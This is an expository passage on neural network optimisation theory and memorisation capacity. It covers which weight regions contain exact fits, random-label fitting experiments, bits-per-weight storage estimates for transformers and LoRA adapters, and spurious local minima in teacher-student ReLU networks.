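With a full collection, the network can match the labels from left to right, much as in the construction with n thresholds. At each new point, a positive and a negative unit become active for the first time. Neither can be switched off without leaving the region, but one can be made twice as large as the other. Which one is larger determines whether the output moves up or down, and their overall size determines how far.

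For n = 10 points and a failure rate of ε = 10%, the required width is 4n·log(2n/ε), or about 212 units. About ten units are enough for a fit to exist, but the theorem requires about 20 times as many because the thresholds are random.

### More regions fit a parabola

With one input variable, the width at which most sampled regions contained a fit grew roughly as n log n, in line with the theorem. More regions contained a fit for labels on a parabola than for teacher or random labels. With two and five input variables, most regions contained a fit. Karhadkar and colleagues call these results consistent with their rank theorem, but that theorem only excludes bad minima and doesn't show that a region contains a fit.

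The earlier three-point construction, which is not from their paper, suggests why the parabola is easier. The squares needed only positive output weights because they lie on a curve that always bends upwards, while the alternating labels needed weights of both signs.

The same reasoning shows which regions can contain a fit. Straight lines joining neighbouring data points form a path that bends up or down at every point except the two ends. Each unit adds one bend, upwards if its output weight is 1 and downwards if it is −1. If its threshold lies between two neighbouring inputs, it can supply the bend at either of them or divide it between both. A region can contain a fit only if every interior point has a unit of the right sign in one of the two gaps beside it. This condition is also sufficient if the network has a positive and a negative unit that are on for every input, because they can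 set the overall level and slope. More than nine in ten uniform-He networks of width 20 have such a pair.

Take ten evenly spaced inputs from −0.9 to 0.9 and half the units of each sign. Under uniform-He initialisation, each threshold has a 5% chance of landing in any particular gap. The share of random networks that meet the condition on bends is then as follows:

| Width | Labels on a parabola | Labels whose bends alternate up and down |
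|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2% |
| 40 | 40% | 34% |
| 80 | 89% | 89% |

Random labels fall between the two columns but closer to the second, because neighbouring bends go in opposite directions 72% of the time. The parabola has an advantage because one unit can serve two neighbouring points, which matters most when units are scarce. The advantage disappears in a wide network, where most gaps contain enough units of both signs. A teacher as wide as the student has bends of both signs at random places, so its labels should behave more like random ones.

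Numerical precision may also make exact fits appear more common for the parabola. Points that are very close together on a parabola lie almost on a straight line, so a region that lacks one bend could still reach a loss the solver counts as zero. Random labels can differ as much between close points as between distant ones. Karhadkar and colleagues tested neither explanation.

### Number and volume

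The one-dimensional theorem counts every region equally, but random initialisation lands in some regions more often than others. In the one-unit example, the fit is in one of four regions, or 25% of them, but 45% of random starts land in that region. The quadratic-program test chooses regions by drawing random weights, so its percentages estimate volume under uniform-He initialisation and don't directly measure the share of regions in the theorem.

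This difference can be large when inputs lie close together, because few random thresholds land in a narrow gap. Karhadkar and colleagues studied the case of one input variable, with all n inputs in [−1, 1] and any two at least φ apart. They proved that if the width is at least (4/φ)·log(n/ε), then J has full rank on all but a fraction ε of the cube in which every hidden weight and bias lies between −1 and 1. For ten evenly spaced points with φ = 0.2 and ε = 10%, this width is 93 units. For ten points drawn at random from [−1, 1], the smallest gap averages about 0.02, and a gap of that size raises the width to about 910 units.

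In higher dimensions, their volume theorem applies to Gaussian weights and uses a number γ to measure how well random units separate the inputs. The required width is

(8/γ²)·log(d0/ε) + (2/γ)·(n/d0 + 1).

For mutually perpendicular inputs, γ is 1/2. If two inputs of equal length are 1.8 degrees apart, a random unit without a bias puts them on opposite sides of its threshold 1% of the time, so γ can't exceed 0.01 and the first term is at least 80,000·log(d0/ε). Both volume results are about the rank of J, so they limit the volume of regions with bad minima but don't measure the volume of regions with a fit.

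### Fits with the smallest weights

The most direct later study is *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025). It added weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and counted regions that contain a global minimum of the penalised loss. As the penalty shrinks to zero, this minimum approaches the exact fit with the smallest weights.

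Such fits are much rarer. Boursier and colleagues proved that almost all regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minima if the width is at least of the order of min(n^d0, 2^n)·log(n/ε). Their proof also uses a coupon-collector argument. Some optimal network has at most n + 1 active units, so a region that includes those units' patterns contains an optimum. The number of possible patterns is far larger than 2n here. Ten points in general position allow 40 patterns per unit in two dimensions and 1,024 in five, if the units have no biases and the sign of the output weight counts as part of the pattern.

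Widths of this order can be necessary when the inputs are mutually perpendicular. With 40 such inputs and nonzero labels, at most about 0.1% of the regions of a network 1,000 units wide contain a global minimum. Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, fails to reach the global minimum with at least 99.9% probability if the initial hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Without the penalty, gradient flow may still reach an exact fit with larger weights.

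Boursier and colleagues then repeated the region test with weight decay, using Gaussian inputs and labels from a teacher of width 10. They sampled 100 regions for each of five datasets. The share of regions with a global minimum approached 100% only when the width passed the number of possible patterns, and the same was true with uniform random labels. At smaller widths, up to about 10% of regions contained a bad stationary point. Sampling regions by drawing Gaussian weights gave broadly similar results, though some datasets needed less width.

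The source of the labels mattered more in a test with many more examples. With teacher labels, the share of regions with a bad minimum seemed to vanish as n grew, even in narrow networks. Boursier and colleagues suspect that this happens because the teacher is small and noiseless, and that the width needed then depends on the teacher's size instead of on n. They note that it is still unknown whether, without weight decay, a width of about n/d0 is enough for most regions to contain a fit when there is more than one input variable.

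### Whether training reaches the fit

Training can leave a region that contains a fit, as the one-unit network did at a learning rate of 1, or enter such a region from one without a fit. The share of regions that contain a fit is therefore not the same as the success rate of training.

In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) measured that success rate directly for random labels. They drew inputs from the unit sphere and labels from a normal distribution, and trained networks with one hidden layer from random starts. A run succeeded if its relative error fell below 0.25% within 15,000 steps. For n = 100 and n = 200, they varied d0 and d1 and ran ten trials per combination. Success went from rare to common near the line d0·d1 = n, and the change was closer to the line for the larger dataset. By the earlier dimension count, a network with fixed output weights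 can't be expected to fit random labels exactly below that line, so gradient descent began to succeed almost as soon as the count allowed an exact fit.

Their theorems require much wider networks. For random inputs on the sphere with n between d0 and a constant times d0², they proved convergence for a smooth activation function when d0·d1 is at least of the order of n², and for ReLU when it is at least of the order of n⁴/d0². With 100 examples in 20 dimensions, the observed threshold is about five units. Ignoring constants, the theorems require 500 units for the smooth activation and 12,500 for ReLU.

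The rank of J helps explain the observed threshold. Under suitable scaling, a very wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move, so J stays almost constant. Training in this regime, called lazy training, amounts to solving n linear equations, which have a solution for any labels if J has rank n. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2020) proved that for random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, the linear model can fit arbitrary labels once d0·d1 exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. In an experiment with 20 input dimensions and noisy polynomial labels, the training error dropped sharply to zero at about d0·d1 = n. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi found almost the same threshold with random labels, as expected from the rank argument.

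To guarantee that gradient descent fits the data, the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ must stay far enough above zero during training, which is a stronger condition than full rank. Much of the extra width in the theorems ensures that it does. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, bounded this eigenvalue at initialisation for inputs on a sphere of any dimension. For deep networks, *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) established a lower bound when the last two hidden layers have about n weights between them, up to logarithmic factors. Far less width is enough when the inputs are high-dimensional and only weakly correlated. For such data, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that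 gradient flow reaches a global minimum with high probability using only about log n units.

Training can also start in one of the exceptional regions. Biases often start at zero, which puts every threshold at zero when there is only one input variable. Each unit then has one of only two patterns, and J has rank at most 4, however wide the network and however large the dataset. A theorem about most of the (2n)^d1 regions doesn't cover such starts. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) describes a large class of one-dimensional data sources for which, with high probability, gradient descent from standard random weights finds only a bad local minimum. The trained network essentially performs linear regression even when the target is curved.

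Adding width doesn't always help training reach an exact fit. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) found that extra units make global minima easier to reach when the labels come from a teacher. However, *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proved that, for one regression problem with noisy labels, networks of any width that start from very small weights end close to the ordinary least-squares line once n exceeds about d0³·log d0. The units align in a few directions early in training, and the network never fits the noise, although a wide enough network has weight settings that would.

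## Random labels as a measure of what a trained network can store

Training can fail to find weights that fit the data even when such weights exist, so we can't tell from a network's size how much data it will fit in practice. To measure this directly, researchers train the network on random labels, keeping the architecture and training procedure fixed, and increase the number of examples until the network can no longer fit them. The other examples give no information about a random label, so if the network gets more labels right than chance would explain, its weights must hold information about them.

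### Six versions of one dataset

The practice grew out of the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who weren't looking for the breaking point. They trained standard image networks on six versions of CIFAR-10:

- True labels: the original images and labels.
- Partially corrupted labels: with probability p, a random class replaces an image's label.
- Random labels: a random class replaces every label.
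- Shuffled pixels: one permutation, the same for all images, rearranges the pixels.
- Random pixels: a different permutation rearranges each image.
- Gaussian: noise with the mean and variance of the original images replaces the pixels.

Zhang and colleagues kept the settings they had used for the true labels, and the networks could still fit the altered data. Without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, all five networks below matched 100% of the true training labels. They matched almost as many of the random training labels, but their test accuracy was then at chance (10%).

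| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
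| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. Inception began to fit random pixels and Gaussian images sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels. With partially corrupted labels, the networks fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones at every level of corruption, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as corruption increased.

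ImageNet was a harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger network, Inception V3, matched 95.20% of the random labels with no retuning, and Zhang and colleagues thought better settings would probably have raised this to 100%. It matched 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, but it was tested only at its own default strength, and a weaker penalty might have let it fit them.

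None of the CIFAR-10 runs came near a storage limit. A random choice among ten classes contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per weight of the small Inception network. Finding out how much more the network could store would require adding data until training fails.

### The largest dataset that a network fits

Trained capacity, the amount of data that a network fits under a stated procedure, can change with the optimiser alone.

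Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured it as a number of examples. For each network they went through the following steps:

1. Train the network from random weights on a small random sample.
2. If it reaches 100% training accuracy, draw new weights and a new, larger sample, and train again.
3. If it falls short, repeat the run with three more random seeds.
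4. When no run succeeds, record the largest sample size that the network fitted.

Stopping a run too early would make the capacity look smaller than it is, so the researchers accepted a run as finished only if it met three conditions. The gradient had to be smaller than a threshold they set by hand for each type of network. The average loss had to go ten epochs without falling (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current weights, had to have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss still curved downwards in some direction, as it does at a saddle point.

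A network stuck in a bad local minimum can pass all three checks, so they show only that training has converged. Lowering the accuracy target from 100% to 98% did not significantly change the results.

Most image collections are too small for this search, so the researchers also generated 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. The networks fitted far fewer random labels on these images than they had weights, and the number of labels rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In one variant with 8-bit weights, a network fitted about a quarter as many random labels as it had weights. A linear model can fit as many real-valued labels as it has weights. The common rule of thumb that a neural network can do the same overestimated how many labels these networks could fit.

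With true labels, however, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had weights, while fully connected networks did not. If a network has found a rule that gives the right label, it doesn't need to store that label separately. The more true labels a network could fit relative to random ones, the smaller the difference between its training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. But the configurations also differed in size, which could influence both the relative number of true labels fitted and the difference in performance.

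With true labels, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, fitted more data than gradient descent on the whole dataset. This advantage disappeared with random labels, so it probably came from finding rules rather than from better storage. Convolutional networks fitted more data per weight than fully connected networks and vision transformers even when the labels were random, so their efficiency can't come from generalisation alone.

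### Counting stored bits

Unlike a count of examples, a count of bits gives more weight to a label chosen from a thousand classes than to one chosen from two, and it counts partly learned labels in part.

Suppose that each label is one of V equally likely options. Someone who has the inputs but knows nothing about the labels needs log₂ V bits to write down each one. With the trained network to hand, an efficient code needs only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The network therefore saves log₂ V + log₂ p bits on that label. Over the whole training set it saves

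M = Σⱼ (log₂ V + log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ)).

With ten classes, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 saves nothing. At 0.5 it saves 2.32 bits, and at 0.99 it saves 3.31 of the possible 3.32. At 0.01 it loses 3.32 bits, because it gives the wrong labels a total probability of 0.99.

A network that has never seen the labels can't save any bits on average. If it gives the V options probabilities p₁ to p_V, its average saving is log₂ V plus the mean of log₂ pₖ. The logarithm curves downwards, so that mean is at most the logarithm of the mean probability, log₂(1/V), and the average saving is at most zero. A total saving well above zero must therefore come from information about these particular labels in the weights. Weights that occupy S bits of computer memory can't save more than S bits on average.

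In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues applied this measure to transformers, the architecture behind language models. They used sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. They trained each network on datasets of increasing size and took the largest M as its capacity.

The networks stored small datasets almost completely in their weights. As the datasets grew, M levelled off at a value that rose smoothly with network size, at between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight. Across 16 architectures with 16-bit weights, the average was 3.51 bits per weight, and individual values ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Doubling the memory by using 32-bit weights raised the average to only 3.83, an increase of about 9%.

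Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss the best weights. A million training steps were not enough for the largest datasets. In one network, M was nearly the same for most datasets, but the two largest reached only about 80% and 55% of that level. Each step used 2,048 sequences, so in a million steps the network was trained on each sequence in a set of eight million only about 256 times.

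Statisticians have another measure for small networks that never come close to interpolation. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip a few 0/1 labels, retrain, and record how far the fitted values at those points move towards the new labels. The sum of these responses over all n points is the generalised degrees of freedom. A model that always predicts the average label scores 1, since flipping one label moves its prediction by 1/n, and a network that interpolates every labelling scores n. They tried the measure on labels independent of the inputs, with networks of as few as 26 weights. Unlike M, it depends on how strongly the network responds to a changed label rather than on how well it fits any one set of labels.

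### Why the bits per weight differ

Later studies used much the same formula and found quite different values. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers while studying delayed generalisation. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters, which are small sets of weights trained on top of a frozen model. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix and trains only those two. The dimension they share is the adapter's rank.

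| Study | Random data | Trained weights | Longest training | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 64 tokens per sequence, 11 bits each | 80,000 to 6.9 million | 1,000,000 steps | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | The same | 2.2 million | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | The same | 12,000 to 197,000 | 256,000 steps | 2.0 to 3.4 |
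| Song and Ye | One label per four-token input, 6.8 bits | 5,550 to 20,658 | 5,000 epochs | 0.785 |

When Tan and colleagues trained the whole model, they came close to the 32-bit value of Morris and colleagues, which suggests that the measurement is repeatable when the data and training aims are similar. Song and Ye trained under much harsher conditions, with strong weight decay (a coefficient of 1.0) and dropout of 0.2. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had found that weight decay lowers trained capacity, and dropout disturbs the stored labels at every step. Song and Ye also stopped training after 100 epochs without a clear improvement in the loss. Even on their largest dataset, which had 9,300 examples, they trained for at most about 95,000 steps, a tenth as many as Morris and colleagues.

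The tasks also differed. Song and Ye's networks had to store only one label for each input of four random tokens, while in the other two studies every token in a sequence was also a target. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap. The 0.785 is also the slope of a fitted line that doesn't pass through zero. A line forced through zero gives 0.830, and the smallest network alone stored about 0.88 bits per weight. The slope still works well as the common scale Song and Ye needed to compare their own networks, whatever the true limit is.

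Adapters are limited in a different way, because they can only act through a network that cannot change. How much they store depends heavily on where they are placed. With about 37,000 trained weights each, adapters on the feedforward layers stored 3.06 bits per weight, and adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from earlier tokens, stored 2.03. A set of 190 trained input vectors, with about as many weights in total, stored only 0.19 bits per weight.

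A rank-16 adapter stored just 0.71 bits per weight on a frozen network with random weights, against 2.80 on a pretrained network. Tan and colleagues noticed that the random network's output layer was too small in scale to give any token a high probability. The network turns output scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, and its highest possible score was about 3.8 while the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. The best attainable probability was then e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047), or about 2%, which saves at most half of a token's 11 bits. When they added one trainable number to multiply all the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight. This was slightly more than on the pretrained network with the same addition, so the adapter did not need the features that pretraining builds to store this much.

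### Several tests under one name

"Fitting random data" can mean fitting random labels on real images, real labels on random images, or random values for both. The labels are equally unpredictable in the first two cases, but the inputs differ in how easily a network can tell them apart. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that replacing the images with Gaussian noise raised the capacity of both convolutional and fully connected networks. Like Zhang and colleagues, they attribute this to noise images lying far apart in high-dimensional space. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way lowered the capacity of convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels, but did not affect that of fully connected networks.

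How many images a network can fit also depends on the number of classes. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues randomly merged the 100 classes of the image collection CIFAR-100 into fewer, larger ones. As the number of classes rose, networks fitted fewer images with true labels but more with random labels. The researchers suggest that when there are few classes, random labelling forces the network to put many dissimilar images together, against its tendency to group similar ones. Each label also carries more information when there are more classes, 6.6 bits with 100 classes against 1 bit with two. With random labels, the number of stored bits must therefore have risen faster than the number of images, so the bits stored per weight could not have been the same for every number of classes.

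The information in a real-valued label depends on how closely the network's output must match it. Zhang and colleagues' construction covers real-valued labels, but their experiments used only classes. Suppose a label is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and we accept any output within 0.01 of it. The accepted window is a hundredth of the range, so the label carries about log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, the same as a random label among 100 classes. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 adds 3.3 bits, so a capacity figure for real-valued outputs means little unless the tolerance is given.

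We can apply this to the experiments of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, whose networks began to fit normally distributed labels at about one label per hidden weight. According to information theory, recording such a label with a squared error of D times its variance takes at least ½ log₂(1/D) bits. They counted a fit as successful at a relative error of 0.25%. Even if this refers to the squared error, which is the more lenient reading, each weight held at least 4.3 bits. That is more than the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues found, and in a far simpler network, so 3.6 bits is not a general ceiling for neural networks.

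### How width and training time grow with the dataset

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, varied network width and dataset size together. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths, from 2 to 256 channels in the first layer, on five nested portions of CIFAR-10, from 3,125 to all 50,000 images. They trained each combination with true labels, with random labels, and with random pixels (freshly drawn noise in place of the images). They also compared keeping the batch size and learning rate fixed with raising both in proportion to the dataset size, which kept the number of updates per epoch about the same. Each of the 240 runs stopped at 100% training accuracy or after 100 epochs.

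In each condition there was a frontier between widths that fitted the data and widths that didn't. It was roughly a straight line when both width and dataset size were on logarithmic scales, which means that the required width grew as a power of n. The exponents were:

| Data | Fixed batch size and learning rate | Scaled batch size and learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
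| Random labels | about 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.54 to 0.93 |

Most weights in such a network connect one widened layer to another, so their number grows roughly as the square of the width. If the only limit were a fixed number of bits per weight, the exponent for random labels would be 0.5. At the measured exponent of 0.4, fitting sixteen times as much data takes about three times the width and nine times the weights. At 0.7, it takes seven times the width and nearly fifty times the weights. The steep frontiers for random pixels therefore probably reflect difficulty training within 100 epochs rather than a shortage of storage.

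This conflicts with the two earlier studies, in which noise images were easier to fit than real ones. Attri and Guth report that training on random pixels was sometimes unstable, and they ran each configuration only once. Their narrowest networks were also much narrower than those of Zhang and colleagues. Attri and Guth's wide networks fitted random pixels about as quickly as random labels under the fixed policy, so the disagreement may be limited to narrow networks and large batches.

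In a second experiment, they trained 20 networks on the same full dataset, varying only the initial weights. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two networks assign probability 1 to different classes, their average prediction is an even split with one bit of entropy and their separate predictions have zero entropy, so the disagreement is one bit. The disagreement is zero if both assign probability 1 to the same class.

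With true labels, the 20 networks' predictions differed little on either training or test images. With random labels, their predictions diverged during training and then became almost identical on the training images. On test images, their predictions became more confident and differed more as training went on. The class predicted for a test image depended on the initial weights, and all ten classes were about equally likely. This rules out the possibility that the networks gave each new image the label of the nearest training image under a distance measure shared by all the networks, because their predictions would then have matched.

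The networks' disagreement on test images nearly matched that of 20 independent random choices when the pixels were random. It was somewhat lower for real photographs with random labels, so the structure of the photographs may still make the networks' predictions slightly more alike.

The third result concerns how many times a network has to see an example before it learns it. If it stored each example separately, this number should not depend on how many other examples there were. Attri and Guth found that it fell as the dataset grew, even for random labels. For networks four times the base width under the fixed policy, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

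t(n) = a + b/n,

with a about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The constant b was almost the same for all three, between 72,000 and 78,000. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 presentations of each image with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000.

Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, a·n + b, which is a fixed number per example plus a one-off 75,000 or so, or about 700 updates at 108 images per batch. These one-off updates could be a start-up phase, in which the network moves from its random initial weights to a state where it can store examples. A larger dataset gets through this phase in fewer epochs. The scaled policy is consistent with this explanation for random labels, because the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates per epoch rises sixteenfold from the smallest dataset to the largest under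 both policies. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open and did not test this one. They also warn against extrapolating from their formula. Under the scaled policy, networks given 12,500 or more random-pixel images did not memorise them completely within 100 epochs, so the benefit of more data can disappear.

### Is the result a lookup table?

A lookup table stores each entry separately, so adding one entry doesn't make the next easier to add. Some early evidence suggests that networks fit random labels in this way. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A closer look at memorization in deep networks*, found that networks given real data learn shared patterns before they memorise, whereas networks given random labels fit each example independently.

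More recent experiments suggest that networks learn something reusable from random data. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, then replaced them all with new random sequences after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, as expected if the old sequences didn't help predict the new ones. But the networks then learned the new set much faster than the first, and the largest one-layer network memorised some sequences after a single presentation.

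Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the different roles of the attention and feedforward layers. In the one-layer networks, the attention layer learned to summarise the sequence so far in a form that worked at any position, and the feedforward layers stored the particular sequences. The network had completely forgotten the first set of sequences, but it recalled them at better than chance when the researchers combined the old feedforward weights with the new attention weights. The need to learn a general summary would also explain a start-up overhead like the one in Attri and Guth's formula, though convolutional networks have no attention layer and would have to learn one in another way.

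After a network is trained on randomly labelled images, how reusable its features are depends on the layer. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained with Random Labels?* that a network trained first on random labels can sometimes learn true labels or a new task faster afterwards. Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the first layers, which learn features of the images whatever the labels are. They tested each layer of a network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels by classifying test images from the true labels of their 20 nearest neighbours in that layer's features. Compared with the same network before training, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 34.3% for the earliest features, and from about 40% to 12.4%, close to chance, for the last features before the final classifier.

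The result was very different with data augmentation, where each epoch shows the network copies of the images altered by random crops, flips and colour changes, and each copy keeps the label assigned to its original. The network again fitted all the random labels, but the same nearest-neighbour test gave 76.2%, against 91.3% for a network trained on true labels with augmentation. The layers before the final classifier had learned useful features even though the classifier fitted the random labels.

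Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this through trained capacity. When they gave each altered copy its own random label, fitting became harder as the number of copies grew, and eventually impossible within 5,000 epochs' worth of steps. So the network can't store every copy separately. If copies share a label, however, it can save space by giving all copies of an image nearly the same features. Features that ignore crops and colour changes are also good for recognising objects. A control experiment supports this explanation. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers replaced the altered copies with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all given that image's random label. The network had no close resemblance between these photographs to exploit, and accuracy in the test fell back to 12.4%.

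Augmented random labels are no longer entirely random, though, because a network can infer the label of one copy of an image from the others. If memorisation means fitting labels that can't be inferred from other examples, only the original images' labels require it. The useful features come from the rule that augmentation adds to the data, which is that copies of an image share a label. The random labels themselves add no information about the classes.

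### Conditions for comparing two capacity figures

Two capacity figures are comparable only if the following conditions match, or if someone has shown that a difference between them doesn't matter:

- **Training budget.** Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per weight when a network saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times, according to Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. The readings of Tan and colleagues after 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% below those after 256,000.
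- **Optimiser and tuning.** Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest transformer that could store N random facts. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75. When they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, it grew only as the logarithm of N, up to the 49,920 facts they tested.
- **Stopping threshold.** Nguyen and colleagues count a sequence as memorised at 90% accuracy and credit it with all 100 bits, which gives them 0.5 to 1 bits per weight. A record of 100 random bits with a tenth of them wrong contains only about 53 bits of information. On the other hand, sequences just below the threshold count for nothing.
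- **Seeds.** In the search by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, one success in up to four runs is enough. A network that succeeds in 30% of runs passes such a test 76% of the time, but would usually fail if it had only one attempt. Song and Ye instead average the best results of two seeds.
- **Label entropy.** This is log₂ V bits for V equally likely classes, and for real-valued labels it depends on the tolerance.
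- **Input separation.** The extreme case is two identical inputs with different labels, which no network can fit. Song and Ye draw four tokens from a vocabulary of 115, so a set of 9,300 examples has about a one in five chance of containing such a pair. The pair would cost only two bits in their measure, but it would make a perfect fit impossible in a search for the largest n.
- **Which weights count.** In the largest network of Basareh and colleagues, 99% of the weights were in the table that holds a vector for each token. The network stored about 700,000 bits, which is 2.2 bits per weight with the table included and about 152 without it.

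## Teacher labels, for which a fit is known to exist

When a network fails to fit random labels, it may be too small, or training may have failed to find a fit that exists. With teacher labels, we can rule out the first explanation. If the teacher adds no noise and the student has the same type of hidden units and at least as many of them, some setting of the student's weights gives zero error on every possible input. Such a target is called realisable, and if the student doesn't reach zero loss on it, training has failed to find those weights.

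### Copies of the teacher

Many weight settings other than the teacher's own compute the same function. For example, the teacher could be the two-unit network used earlier, f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1).

- Permutation: the student can hold the two units in either order. With 20 units there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, orders.
- Rescaling: as before, a positive factor can move between a unit's hidden and output weights, so 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) can replace max(0, 2x − 1).
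- Spare units: a wider student can give an extra unit an output weight of zero, or split one teacher unit between two of its own, as in max(0, x) = 0.3 · max(0, x) + 0.7 · max(0, x).

If the output weights are fixed, rescaling is no longer possible and only units with equal output weights can trade places.

On a small training set, a student can reach zero loss with a different function that agrees with the teacher at the training inputs. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved that this can't happen in an idealised case with unlimited Gaussian inputs. Their teacher has M units with no biases, output weights of 1, and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. In any student of the same form with zero loss, every unit's weight vector is a multiple (possibly zero) of some teacher unit's, and the multiples for each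 teacher unit add up to 1. A student with M units therefore has M! isolated perfect fits, while a wider one has infinitely many because it can split a teacher unit among several of its own in any proportion.

### Students that stop short

Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, used a teacher to create a problem with a known best loss. They trained the teacher, a network with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, on half of the MNIST training images, then replaced the labels of the other half with the teacher's probabilities for the ten digits. They then trained students of four sizes on these probabilities by stochastic gradient descent. None reached zero cost, although two of them were at least as large as the teacher. The final training costs were 0.0183 for the smallest student, 0.0170 for the one the same size as the teacher and 0.0168 for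 the largest.

Sagun and colleagues took this as evidence of a "floor", a narrow band of loss values in which descent methods stop. But if the students were trained with cross-entropy, as the teacher was, even an exact copy of the teacher would have a loss above zero. For example, when the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two digits, a student that assigns the same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.325, the lowest value possible. If students of very different sizes all came close to such a minimum, we would expect their losses to be nearly equal, as they were. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training failed.

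In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) avoided this problem by using the squared loss, whose minimum is exactly zero here. They studied the idealised teachers described above and used a formula to compute the expected loss over all Gaussian inputs, so there was no finite training set to overfit. For each combination of teacher and student width up to 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. The table gives the share of runs that ended near a bad local minimum.

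| Teacher units | Student of equal width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

A run that seems stuck might only be moving very slowly, so Safran and Shamir proved that the minima were real. At each stopping point, they used exact arithmetic to show that the gradient was tiny, that the loss curved upwards in every direction, and that the curvature could not change quickly nearby. It follows that a true local minimum lies within two millionths of each stopping point. The loss there was too high for the minimum to be global.

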